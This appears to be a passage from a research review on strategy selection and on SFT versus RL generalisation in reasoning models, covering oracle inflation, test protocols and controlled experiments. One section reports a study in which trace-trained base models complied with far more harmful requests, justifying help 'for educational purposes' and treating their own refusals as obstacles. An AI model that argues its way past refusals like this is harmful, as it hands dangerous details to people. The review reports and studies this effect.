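A test of strategy selection can use an unseen dataset that contains only familiar kinds of problem. Xu and colleagues tested TATA on two sets of word problems that were absent from its training data, but that data included thousands of other word problems from GSM8K. A better test would hold out a whole kind of problem, such as logic puzzles. It should also include some kinds for which the most common strategy in the training labels is a bad choice, since otherwise a model that always chose that strategy would do well.

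### How much of the possible gain a selector captures

Two selectors that each gain three points over the best fixed strategy may not be equally good, because one may have had five points to gain and the other thirty. The *share of headroom* takes this into account:

share of headroom = (selector − best fixed) / (oracle − best fixed)

Each term is an average accuracy on the same problems. A share of 0 means that the selector does only as well as the best fixed strategy, 1 means that it matches the oracle, and a negative share means that it does worse than the best fixed strategy. The measure comes from research on choosing among algorithms, where *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) used a version of it to compare entries. According to the survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), selection helps when the algorithms are good at different problems and features that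 are quick to compute can be used to predict which algorithm will work best on a problem.

On *StyleBench*, the best fixed strategy scored 54.0%, and choosing the best strategy for each dataset would have scored about 55.2%. With the second figure as the oracle, the SFT selector's share is −0.6 and the GRPO selector's is 4.3. A share can exceed 1 here only because this oracle is limited to one strategy per dataset.

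These shares are also unstable, because the headroom is only about one percentage point. An error of half a point in a selector's accuracy would change its share by more than 0.4. Small headroom is common when the oracle chooses once per dataset. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the best single combination of model and prompt scored 77.6%, and picking the best combination for each benchmark raised this to 79.6%.

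Averaging the share over individual problems can give a very different result from calculating it once for the whole test. The share for a single problem is also undefined when the best fixed strategy is already the best choice for that problem. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) reports both figures for a selector of route-finding algorithms. In one test, the selector captured 48% of the headroom overall but 76% on average over the few problems without ties. The overall figure is better for most purposes, because it gives more weight to problems where the choice matters more.

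### The inflated oracle

Suppose five strategies each have an independent 50% chance of solving any problem on each try. The strategies are equally good, so no selector can average more than 50%. But if a researcher tries each strategy once and counts a problem as solved by the oracle whenever at least one try succeeds, the oracle scores 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A selector that scores 50% then appears to have 47 points of room for improvement when it has none.

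Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two quantities. If strategy s solves a problem with probability pₛ, then

best single choice = maxₛ pₛ

at least one success = 1 − Πₛ(1 − pₛ), if the tries are independent

If ten options each succeed 10% of the time, the best single choice scores 10%, but the chance that at least one option succeeds is 65%. The 65% figure applies to a system that runs every option and can recognise a correct answer, whereas a selector must choose one option before it sees any answers.

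Chen compared the two using 30 answers per question from each of 11 open models. The difference was 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH problems and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions. These differences are much smaller than in the invented examples, partly because the difference shrinks when the best model rarely fails, but they are still large compared with the gains that most selectors achieve.

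Running each strategy several times and taking the highest success rate reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it, because the highest of several estimates tends to be one that got lucky. With five strategies that all have a true success rate of 50%:

| Tries per strategy | Apparent oracle score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 8 | 70% |
| 64 | 57% |

The solution is to pick the best strategy for each problem using one set of tries and score it on another. In this example, the oracle would then score 50% on average, however many tries there were. If some strategies really are better, this method slightly underestimates the oracle score, because noise in the first set sometimes leads to the wrong pick. On average, the true oracle score lies between the two estimates.

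Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, show that much of the measured headroom from picking the best model for each problem can be noise. They trained five copies of a seven-billion-parameter model that differed only in the random seed, and ran each copy 16 times on 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if a copy solved it in at least 10% of its runs. Picking the best copy for each problem seemed to cover 11.3 percentage points more than the best single copy. When they shuffled each problem's results among the five copies at random, the gap was still 9.6 points. When they picked copies using eight of the runs and scored them on the other eight, the gap fell to 2.0 points.

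Not all headroom disappears in this way. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studied an oracle that chose, for each problem, how many answers to include in a majority vote. The oracle seemed to beat a single answer by 14 points with one model and 17 with another. Using separate samples for choosing and scoring lowered its score by only 2.2 and 2.6 points, although the full inflation may be nearer four or five points, according to the paper.

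Results are least reliable with only one sample per problem. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), an oracle for one pair of models scored between 95.2% and 98.0%, depending on which sample the researchers kept. That 2.8-point range is larger than the estimated headroom for choosing between the models, which was only 0.58 points.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the inflation, because a strategy can still succeed by chance on a particular wording of a problem, which no selector could predict. Testing several wordings of each problem would show how often this happens.

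### A small test protocol

A reader with one small open model could run the following test. It uses three strategies: answering directly, reasoning step by step and writing code.

1. **Choose six kinds of problem.** Train the selector on four of them and hold out two. At least one of the held-out kinds should need a strategy that was rare in the training labels.
2. **Build the test sets.** Collect 200 new problems of the four training kinds and write a reworded copy of each. For 100 of them, also write a close variant that should need a different strategy. For example, change 20 × 30 to 4,817 × 3,926. Add 200 problems of the held-out kinds, for a total of 700.
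3. **Measure every strategy.** Freeze the solver and run each strategy 16 times on each problem, which takes 33,600 attempts. Use eight results to find the best strategy and keep the other eight for scoring. Drop any pair in which the best strategy didn't behave as intended.
4. **Run the selector.** Record its choice for each problem, and score that choice by the success rate of the chosen strategy in the second set of results. Record the probabilities too, since greedy choices can hide a difference that the selector has learned.
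5. **Compare it with simple baselines.** Set all of them up using only the training problems.

| Baseline | What it means if the selector does better |
|---|---|
| The best fixed strategy | Choosing is worthwhile |
| Random choices in the selector's own proportions | The choices respond to the problem |
| The best strategy for each training kind | The selector does more than recognise the kind of problem |
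| The label of the most similar training problem | It does more than match similar problems |
| The same model before training, asked to choose | The training helped |

The baseline that copies the most similar problem's label is stronger than it sounds. *The Routing Plateau* compared 21 ways of choosing among models, and methods of this kind did about as well as most of the others.

6. **Report three results.** Give the share of headroom separately for the familiar and held-out kinds. For the reworded problems, give the share on which the choice stayed the same. For the close variants, give the share of pairs on which the selector chose correctly both times. A selector that always picks the same strategy will score zero on these pairs, and one that picks at random among the three will score about 11%.
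7. **Change the solver and the list.** Repeat the test with a second solver, after showing the selector that solver's results on 20 other problems. Then return to the original solver and add a fourth strategy and a decoy, with a description of each.

With 200 problems, small gains will be hard to tell from chance. Suppose the selector departs from the best fixed strategy on 30% of the problems, and the two strategies' success rates differ by about 40 points on each of those. The standard error of the gain is then about 1.5 points, so a gain of less than three points could easily be luck. The selector has probably memorised which strategy goes with which kind of problem if it clearly beats the best fixed strategy on the familiar kinds, but does no better there than the nearest-neighbour baseline and loses its lead over the fixed strategy on the held-out kinds.

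## Whether fine-tuning on reasoning traces transfers at all

Doubts about trained strategy selectors draw on the broader claim that SFT makes a model repeat its training data, while RL teaches skills that carry over to new problems. The claim comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). If it were true of all SFT, better labels and written reasons would do little for a selector trained on examples. Later work has found that much of SFT's failure to generalise is due to the training data, the length of training and the model. These studies mostly trained models to solve problems rather than to choose strategies, so they are only indirect evidence about selection.

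### A rule that changes after training

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, GeneralPoints, a model gets four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, every hand contained at least one of them, and the prompt stated the new values. In the second, V-IRL, a model follows written directions through real streets. The model trained with compass directions ("north", "southeast") and then had to use relative ones ("left", "slightly right") in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

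Chu and colleagues started all the models from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after a first round of SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of compute. The table shows accuracy under the new rules. The navigation figures give accuracy on single steps. In the version with images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes.

| Task under the new rule | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
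|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The pattern was similar when the pictures changed and the rules stayed the same. After training on black cards, RL raised accuracy on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on New York streets, RL raised the score on routes in nine cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test has only 18 routes, so SFT's loss is one route and RL's gain is eleven.

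RL still needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the card game without SFT, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the program could not extract an answer to reward. RL also could not restore the accuracy of a model that had been overfitted by too much SFT and got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new navigation rule.

RL's gains on the card game are small, and they depended on allowing the model several attempts. After a wrong answer, the model received a message from a checker, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 6 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points when it had one. The main SFT runs used only correct first answers. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on data that included failed attempts and the checker's messages, and accuracy under the new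 rule still fell. They concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT and not from its data, but this extra data still contained only one rule for the face cards.

### Instructions the model had stopped reading

Each SFT example for the card game lists the cards, their values and a formula, with no reasoning. Because a king is worth 10 in every example, "kings count as 10" and "kings count as whatever the prompt states" fit the training data equally well. The RL reward for the training rule doesn't distinguish between the two readings either. RL may have preserved the model's existing behaviour of following the prompt because it tends to change a model less than SFT does.

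Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer with "up", "down", "left" or "right", then renamed the commands in the prompt, changing "up" to "1", for example. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate fell from 92% to zero. When they scored its answers to the new prompt by the old names, it succeeded 90% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the new command names, a part of the prompt that had never changed in training.

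The remedy was to vary that part. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues used four random words as the commands and explained them in the prompt. For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried training on written-out reasoning, and on both together. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, numbered commands | Cards, usual rule | Cards, J = Q = K = 7 | Cards, J = 11, Q = 12, K = 13 |
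|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 92% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 91% | 82% | 72% | 6% |
| Reasoning traces | 99% | 43% | 96% | 93% | 86% |
| Traces, varied prompts | 99% | 95% | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 43% | 28% | 92% | 83% | 76% |

Varied prompts alone barely helped on the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, shown in the last column. To apply it, the model has to read the new rule and also calculate with numbers above 10, which face cards never stood for in training. Models trained only on answers solved 2% to 4% of hands that contained a number from 14 to 19, so reading the rule correctly would not have been enough. Reasoning traces let the model work through the unfamiliar arithmetic.

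A sample test prompt printed by Chu and colleagues gives the new card values, but its description of the output format gives the old ones. If the real test prompts had the same error, both the SFT and the RL models would have received contradictory instructions. The error is unlikely to explain the result, because SFT on answers still failed with Lin and colleagues' template, which states the same values in both places.

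The comparison with RL is weaker evidence. RL did badly on Sokoban even with the usual commands, so it was a poor baseline there. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on tests that included the changed versions. The reasoning traces came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained with RL on the same task.

The command names are the most useful part of this work for strategy selection. A selector's prompt usually contains a fixed list of strategies, and SFT may teach the selector to ignore that list in the same way. It would then keep answering "chain of draft" after someone changed what the name meant or added a better option. Varying the names, order and descriptions of the strategies during training should make the selector's choice depend on them, though Lin and colleagues did not try this.

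### Performance that falls before it rises

The strongest counterargument to the slogan comes from work on long reasoning traces. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,480 maths problems with correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, each including a long chain of thought. (This is a different Ren from the author of the work on learning dynamics.) They tested the models on maths, programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA) and following precise instructions (IFEval). The table shows averages over three training runs of Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no instruction tuning. AIME24 is the 2024 edition of the AIME maths competition.

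| Passes over the data | AIME24 | Programming | Science | Instructions | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 1 | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 8 | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

By the end of training, every score in the table was above its starting point. After only one pass through the data, the model had improved a lot in maths and a little in programming and science, but had become worse at following instructions. Stopping there would have produced results that roughly fit the usual view of SFT as narrow. The model first learned to write very long responses and only later to reach answers, and its responses became shorter as they improved.

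Not every score recovers. On programming, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B fell from 7.8% to 0.2% and then rose to 43.8%, but its score for following instructions fell from 55.2% to 42.3% and did not recover. Very aggressive training also did harm. Qwen3-14B's scores eventually dropped broadly, even in maths, when it was trained for 16 passes at a constant learning rate twice as high.

Repetition helped more than variety when the amount of training was fixed. Ren and colleagues trained two copies of the model for the same number of updates at the same batch size. One saw 2,500 examples eight times and the other saw 20,000 examples once. The first scored 61.7% on AIME24 and 59.9% on science, and the second scored 48.0% and 46.8%. Repeated examples are easier to memorise, so this is further evidence, alongside the logic puzzles of Xie and colleagues, that a model can memorise examples and also learn something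 general. Variety still mattered, since eight passes over all 20,000 examples, in larger batches, gave the best results of the three.

A selector that fails may therefore have been trained too briefly. Guo and colleagues trained theirs for three passes, and their report doesn't show whether its choices were still improving when training stopped. But a one-word label is far easier to fit than a trace of thousands of tokens, so a long initial dip in performance seems less likely for labels.

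### What a toy number game can teach

To find out what was transferring, Ren and colleagues replaced the maths problems with Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions involve a lot of trial and error but hardly any mathematical knowledge. Qwen3-32B again wrote the traces. Another version of the maths data kept the final worked solution but not the long thinking before it. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B after eight passes. MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions in many subjects, and the last column is a reward model's rating of replies to everyday requests.

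| Training data | AIME24 | Programming | MMLU-Pro | Instructions | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Maths with long traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| Maths without long traces | 17.0% | 40.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| Countdown with long traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 1.36 |

Training on Countdown, a number game, raised the model's competition maths score by 27 points, while training on worked solutions to real maths problems raised it by about two. The obvious explanation is that the model learned a procedure of trying, checking and going back, which is useful well beyond the game.

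The same data barely changed InternLM2.5-20B's score on AIME24, which went from 1.7% to 2.3%. This larger but weaker model reached 16.7% after training on maths with long traces, so it could learn from such traces. Ren and colleagues suggest that Countdown supplies a procedure but no mathematics, and that InternLM lacked the mathematical knowledge to apply it. Qwen3-14B's original training may also have included similar traces, in which case Countdown may have prompted it to use a way of reasoning it already had.

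Very small models mostly learned to write at length. After the full maths training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 5.0% on AIME24, slightly below its starting score. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Ren and colleagues compared how well this model and the 14B model predicted the words in the training traces. The smaller model was furthest behind on words such as "therefore", "alternatively", "wait" and "check", which often mark a decision about what to do next, and had much less trouble with routine calculation. This is a discouraging sign for selectors built on small models, although picking a strategy from a list is a different task from continuing a trace.

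### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Comparisons of SFT and RL often use the same problems but very different amounts of text. During RL, a model may make eight attempts at each problem, while an SFT dataset typically has one solution per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other sets of reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse than RL. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced, SFT scored almost as high as RL. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts raised it to RL's level, perhaps because wrong solutions contain many correct steps. SFT on the best mixture, with 90% of solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B, beat RL.

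Some of the original gap may have come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, the RL model scored 45.7%, and a model trained on single solutions by Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. The much lower score suggests that the scoring program could not find most of the model's answers. This benchmark accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' twelve-task averages.

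The two methods also learn from different problems. GRPO makes no adjustment on a problem when all the attempts fail, whereas SFT trains on the solution regardless. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to recognise objects in photographs. When they used only images that the model had failed on in all eight tries, accuracy rose by 7 points on new photographs but fell by 14 on drawings and other artistic images. When they used images it sometimes got right, accuracy rose by 7 points on photographs and by 1 on the artistic images. This supports leaving out problems that no strategy solves, as Yue and colleagues did when labelling data for their planner.

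In the studies where SFT matched or beat RL at reasoning, the SFT examples came from a stronger model or from one trained with RL. The comparison by Ren and colleagues is the most lopsided. SFT reached 66.0% on AIME24 and GRPO at most 19.7% after the same number of updates, but SFT trained on Qwen3-32B's solutions while GRPO trained only on the model's own attempts. Ren and colleagues do not treat the result as a general ranking. Together, these studies show that SFT can teach a transferable way of reasoning, but they do not show that a model could have found one from its own efforts without RL.

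Hou and colleagues also had a model label the solution methods in the training data, and found 138. With eight solutions per problem instead of one, the data covered more of the rare methods, and the fine-tuned models used those methods more often on MMLU-Pro and got more questions right with them. The models had a larger repertoire, but Hou and colleagues did not test whether a rare method worked better on those questions than a common one would have.

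Their theory supports a more limited claim than their experiments do. They analyse a one-layer network in which each question has K correct methods, and the test prompt contains the cue for only one of them. With RL, the network learns all the methods equally. SFT transfers to a method if that method supplies at least 1/log K of the training answers to the question, and fails at least half the time on methods that supply no more than 1/K. Since the shares add up to one, at most log K methods can pass the first threshold, which is six methods when K is 1,000.

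### A habit that spreads everywhere

Training on long traces can improve how well a model executes one strategy, thinking at length, and push the probability of choosing that strategy towards 1 on every problem. Scores will rise wherever thinking at length works better than what the model did before. These gains can extend to subjects absent from training, which is transfer of execution. Learning to select the strategy would mean using it only where it helps.

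In Ren and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B did far better at competition maths and programming when trained with long traces than without them, but worse at following instructions and handling everyday requests. After maths training, its average reply to an everyday request grew from about 500 tokens to 3,300. A model that chose its strategy well would think at length about maths and programming and answer the other requests more directly.

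The length of the model's reasoning shows some sign of adjustment to the task. A quarter of the way through the first pass, it averaged between 13,800 and 28,300 tokens on eight of the nine benchmarks. By the end, the averages ranged from about 700 tokens for judging whether a text contained invented facts to 16,600 for AIME24. Learning to stop sooner on easier tasks is a modest form of meta-level control, but the model could do this by reasoning until it had an answer, without judging in advance what the problem needed.

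Ren and colleagues also looked for changes of approach within the reasoning by counting words that suggest backtracking ("wait", "mistake"), checking ("verify", "edge case") and switching strategy ("another approach", "instead"). The table shows how often these words appeared per 1,000 tokens on programming problems, first in correct answers and then in incorrect ones.

| Passes over the data | Backtracking | Checking | Switching strategy |
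|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 2.0 | 3.4 / 5.8 |
| ½ | 18.6 / 17.2 | 10.1 / 5.1 | 4.2 / 8.8 |
| 8 | 8.2 / 10.4 | 6.7 / 4.0 | 7.3 / 8.6 |

All three behaviours became more common with training. Checking was more frequent in correct answers, but switching was more frequent in incorrect ones at every stage that Ren and colleagues measured. More switching is therefore not evidence of better choices, though this doesn't show that switching does harm, since a model has more reason to switch on a problem it can't solve. The count of switches is also very loose, because it includes names of methods, such as "greedy" and "binary search", whether or not the model is changing methods. At these rates, an average programming answer would contain about a hundred switches.

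### Habits in the wrong place

For a harmful request, the best strategy is usually to refuse straight away. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. Qwen3-14B complied fully with 20.0% of the requests before training and 53.7% after training on maths with long traces. After training on the same problems without the traces, the figure was 23.3%, so the maths itself was not the main cause of the increase.

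The original model often refused in a sentence or two. The model trained on traces would begin with warnings, justify helping (for example, "for educational purposes") and then give harmful details. A keyword detector found such justifications in 67.3% of its replies, up from 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles and treated its own tendency to refuse as one. These were base models without the safety training that released models normally get, so the figures don't predict how a released model would behave, but they do show a useful habit spreading to requests where it is inappropriate.

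Models can also learn a habit of not thinking from fine-tuning data. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions. Like most ordinary fine-tuning data, the training answers contained a short explanation but no separate block of thinking. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped producing any usable thinking on chemistry, but their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

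With Qwen3-8B, the change carried over to school maths problems, which the model had not been trained to answer without thinking. In its default format, it produced a complete thinking block on only 60% of GSM8K problems. It got 98% of those right but only 80% of the whole set, which implies about 53% on the problems without a complete block. Those problems may have been harder, but most reasoning models solve nearly all of GSM8K easily, so the missing thinking probably caused many errors.

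Nemotron-7B, by contrast, never produced a usable thinking block on chemistry but did so on almost every GSM8K problem. This split follows the training data, in which chemistry answers never came with thinking, though it looks like a choice based on subject. The model couldn't have learned from the chemistry examples when thinking helps, because they didn't compare answering with and without it. Skipping the thinking may still be harmless, since versions of the model that kept much of their thinking scored about the same on chemistry.

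How far the habit spread depended on small details of formatting. Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, kept usable thinking on only 58% of GSM8K problems when the chemistry examples had no thinking block, but on every problem when each example had an empty one. For Qwen3-8B, the empty block was worse. Twist and colleagues found that leaving the empty block out of the training loss preserved much of the thinking in three of the four models, because the loss no longer rewarded them for writing nothing there. The fourth, Olmo-3-7B, often left its thinking unfinished whatever they tried, and training it on thinking written by GPT-5-mini made this worse.

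### The format of the training questions

RL also teaches models habits that depend on superficial features of the data. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train seven-billion-parameter models on the same maths problems in two formats, with five answer options and with none. It also trained models on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. GPT-4o then classified the models' reasoning on six scales, such as whether it worked from the general to the particular or the reverse.

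The format of the training questions changed the reasoning far more than their subject did. Format had an effect of up to 1.5 standard deviations on some scales, while the effect of subject stayed below 0.2. Models trained on multiple-choice questions tended to compare several approaches early and write concisely, while those trained on questions without options followed one line of reasoning and kept checking it. The difference persisted on open-ended requests, where the models trained without options wrote "wait" 8.8 times per answer, compared with 1.9 times for those trained on multiple-choice questions. Lee and colleagues compared subjects only in multiple-choice form, so subject might matter more in other question formats.

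When strategy labels come from mixed sources, a selector may learn to respond to the format of a problem instead of learning which strategy suits each subject. For example, if the science problems in a training set are multiple choice and the maths problems are not, the selector may choose a strategy by whether the problem lists options. This would go unnoticed until it was given a science question without options.

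Lee and colleagues also tried choosing a strategy for each question. They trained small classifiers to predict which side of each scale led to correct answers and told the model to reason that way. Accuracy on GPQA rose from 72.7% to 81.0%. But they gave these instructions only on questions the model had first got wrong, so the score could not fall, and a second attempt would have raised it somewhat even with useless instructions. A fairer baseline is the single best set of instructions for the whole dataset, which reached 79.1% when also used only for second attempts. Choosing by question raised accuracy by a further 1.9 points, or about four of the 198 questions.

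## An experiment that separates having strategies from choosing among them

*StyleBench*'s GRPO selector may lead because it makes better choices, executes strategies better, or both. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues separated choice from execution with a small artificial task. They controlled which strategies a model had learned before reinforcement learning, and they could identify the strategy used in each written answer.

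### Two ways through the same arithmetic

The task uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which the only numbers are 0 to 10 and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. Each problem also renames the numbers at random, so 7 might be "e10" and 3 might be "e2". This makes it harder for a model to rely on maths it already knows.

An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations, and asks for the result. An inversion problem gives the operations and the result, and asks for the starting number. Forward reasoning goes through the operations in order, while backward reasoning undoes them from last to first. Either strategy can solve either type of problem, but for each type, one strategy is always more awkward.

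In one evaluation problem, the solver starts with e10, adds e2, adds e8 and multiplies by e5. In ordinary numerals, this is (7 + 3 + 10) × 4.

- **Forward:** 7 + 3 = 10. Then 10 + 10 = 20, which leaves 9. Then 9 × 4 = 36, which leaves 3.
- **Backward:** Call the answer x. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 4 × 3 = 12 leaves 1. Undoing all three operations gives 3x − 10 − 3, which must equal the starting number, 7. Modulo 11, this is 3x + 9 = 7, so 3x = 9 and x = 3.

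Forward and backward reasoning both give 3, or "e2", but forward reasoning needs only three small sums, while backward reasoning requires setting up and solving an equation. Backward reasoning is easier on inversion problems.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems with two to five operations, split evenly between the two types. One version was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and the mixed model on both, with a strategy chosen at random for each problem. They then trained each version with GRPO on 1,024 harder problems, with six to nine operations, rewarding only correct final answers. They repeated the whole process with three random seeds.

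### Similar scores for different reasons

After SFT, all three versions solved about 80% of new problems with two to five operations. The forward-only model solved nearly all the evaluation problems but only 60–65% of the inversion problems. The backward-only model solved nearly all the inversion problems but only 55–60% of the evaluation problems. The mixed model chose between the strategies at random, so it used the one less suited to the problem about half the time.

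The differences were much larger on problems with six to nine operations:

| Model | Training | All | Evaluation | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | SFT | 57.0% | 97.1% | 10.7% |
| | SFT, then RL on easy problems | 48.0% | 91.7% | 9.3% |
| | SFT, then RL on hard problems | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | SFT | 24.5% | 11.9% | 38.9% |
| | SFT, then RL on easy problems | 18.4% | 10.1% | 25.6% |
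| | SFT, then RL on hard problems | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Mixed | SFT | 47.0% | 64.3% | 27.1% |
| | SFT, then RL on easy problems | 60.0% | 91.5% | 32.2% |
| | SFT, then RL on hard problems | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

Here "easy" means two to five operations and "hard" means six to nine. Judging from the overall scores, evaluation problems made up about 47% of the test problems in the rows for easy RL and about 53% in the other rows, so the scores for each type are safer to compare than the overall ones.

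On these longer problems, the awkward strategy succeeds 9–12% of the time, little better than the 9% expected from guessing one of the eleven numbers. RL on hard problems barely changed this, perhaps because occasional lucky guesses give it little to reinforce.

The best fixed strategy after RL on hard problems is forward reasoning, at 58.3%. An oracle that used the forward-only model for evaluation problems and the backward-only model for inversion problems would score about 98%. The mixed model closed about 95% of the gap between these two scores.

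### Better choice or better execution

The models with one strategy show how much execution can improve by itself. The backward-only model had no other strategy to choose, so its rise from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems must come from better execution.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a simple rule-based program to classify each of the mixed model's answers as forward or backward. This let them distinguish answers that used the awkward strategy from those that used the suitable one but still went wrong. Within about 40 training steps, the model had learned to use forward reasoning on evaluation problems and backward reasoning on inversion problems. Its scores kept rising well after that, as it made fewer mistakes with the strategy it had chosen.

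The single-strategy models' success rates allow a rough estimate of how much each change contributed:

| | Random choice | Suitable strategy every time |
|---|---|---|
| Execution after SFT | 41% | 70% |
| Execution after RL on hard problems | 55% | 98% |

The mixed model actually scored 47.0% before RL and 95.7% after it, so the estimates are reasonable but not exact. Better choice alone adds 29 points and better execution alone adds 14. Together they add 57, more than their sum, because skill at backward reasoning helps little when the model applies it to the wrong problems. This supports Krishnamurthy and colleagues' conclusion that better choice was the main source of improvement.

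RL on easy problems made the models better at choosing a strategy but not at carrying it out. The mixed model's score on long evaluation problems rose from 64.3% to 91.5%, but the backward-only model got worse at long inversion problems. This is probably because GRPO learns only from problems where attempts earn different rewards. After SFT, the models almost always solved short problems when they used the suitable strategy, so most of the mixed model's failures came from using the awkward one. On long inversion problems, even backward reasoning failed 61% of the time at first, so attempts with the same strategy earned different rewards, and the model could learn to carry it out better.

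Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, separated choice from execution differently, by giving a model the beginning of an answer that followed a particular reasoning pattern and letting it finish. They compared models before and after RL and found that RL made successful patterns more common but sometimes hardly changed the success rate of a given pattern. Execution changed much more in *Select and Improve*, which may be because the problems used for RL were harder.

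Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested RL with mostly one type of problem. When 90% were evaluation problems, the mixed model used forward reasoning about 90% of the time. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, so it was still matching strategies to problems. If it had chosen strategies at random in that proportion, it would have solved only about 83% of the problems, given the success rates above.

This is good evidence of selection, but in an easy case. For each type of problem, one strategy is far better than the other, and the wording reveals the type, since only inversion problems mention an unknown x. The models were tested only on the two types they had trained on. The mixed model still chose well on longer problems, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would do so on a new type of problem, or on an evaluation problem reworded to ask for x.

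### The missing control

The mixed SFT data contained no information about which strategy to choose, because the strategy for each problem was random. A model that matched the proportions in its training data, as SFT encourages, would also choose at random. These results therefore don't show that SFT can teach only the strategies and that RL is needed to teach the choice.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, also found that SFT can teach a model two strategies without teaching it to choose between them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles that involve converting resources into other resources until a goal is met. Each puzzle came with two unlabelled solutions, one using breadth-first search, which checks all the options at one depth before going deeper, and one using depth-first search, which follows one line until it has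 to turn back. With eight attempts per puzzle, the model produced valid solutions of both kinds for 189 of 200 puzzles. It never switched strategy before its first error.

Another version of that model learned from prompts that named the strategy. When Li and colleagues removed the name at test time, 960 of its 979 correct solutions were purely breadth-first, although the training data contained equal numbers of examples of each strategy. So a model can have two strategies and use one far more often for reasons unrelated to the problem. Models trained on either strategy alone solved nearly all the test puzzles, so this experiment couldn't show whether a model can learn to pick the better one.

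The missing control in *Select and Improve* is a fourth SFT dataset with forward solutions to all the evaluation problems and backward solutions to all the inversion problems. Everything else would stay the same, including the 2,048 examples and their length. The possible results would have quite different meanings:

| Result of SFT on matched strategies | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The model uses the suitable strategy on short and long problems, and solves about 70% of the long ones | SFT can teach this choice, and the remaining gap to RL is mostly execution |
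| The model still mixes strategies on short problems | SFT has trouble teaching a choice even from correct, consistent examples |
| The model chooses well on short problems but not on long ones | The choice depends on the length of the training problems |
| The model chooses well until the wording changes | The choice depends on a surface cue |

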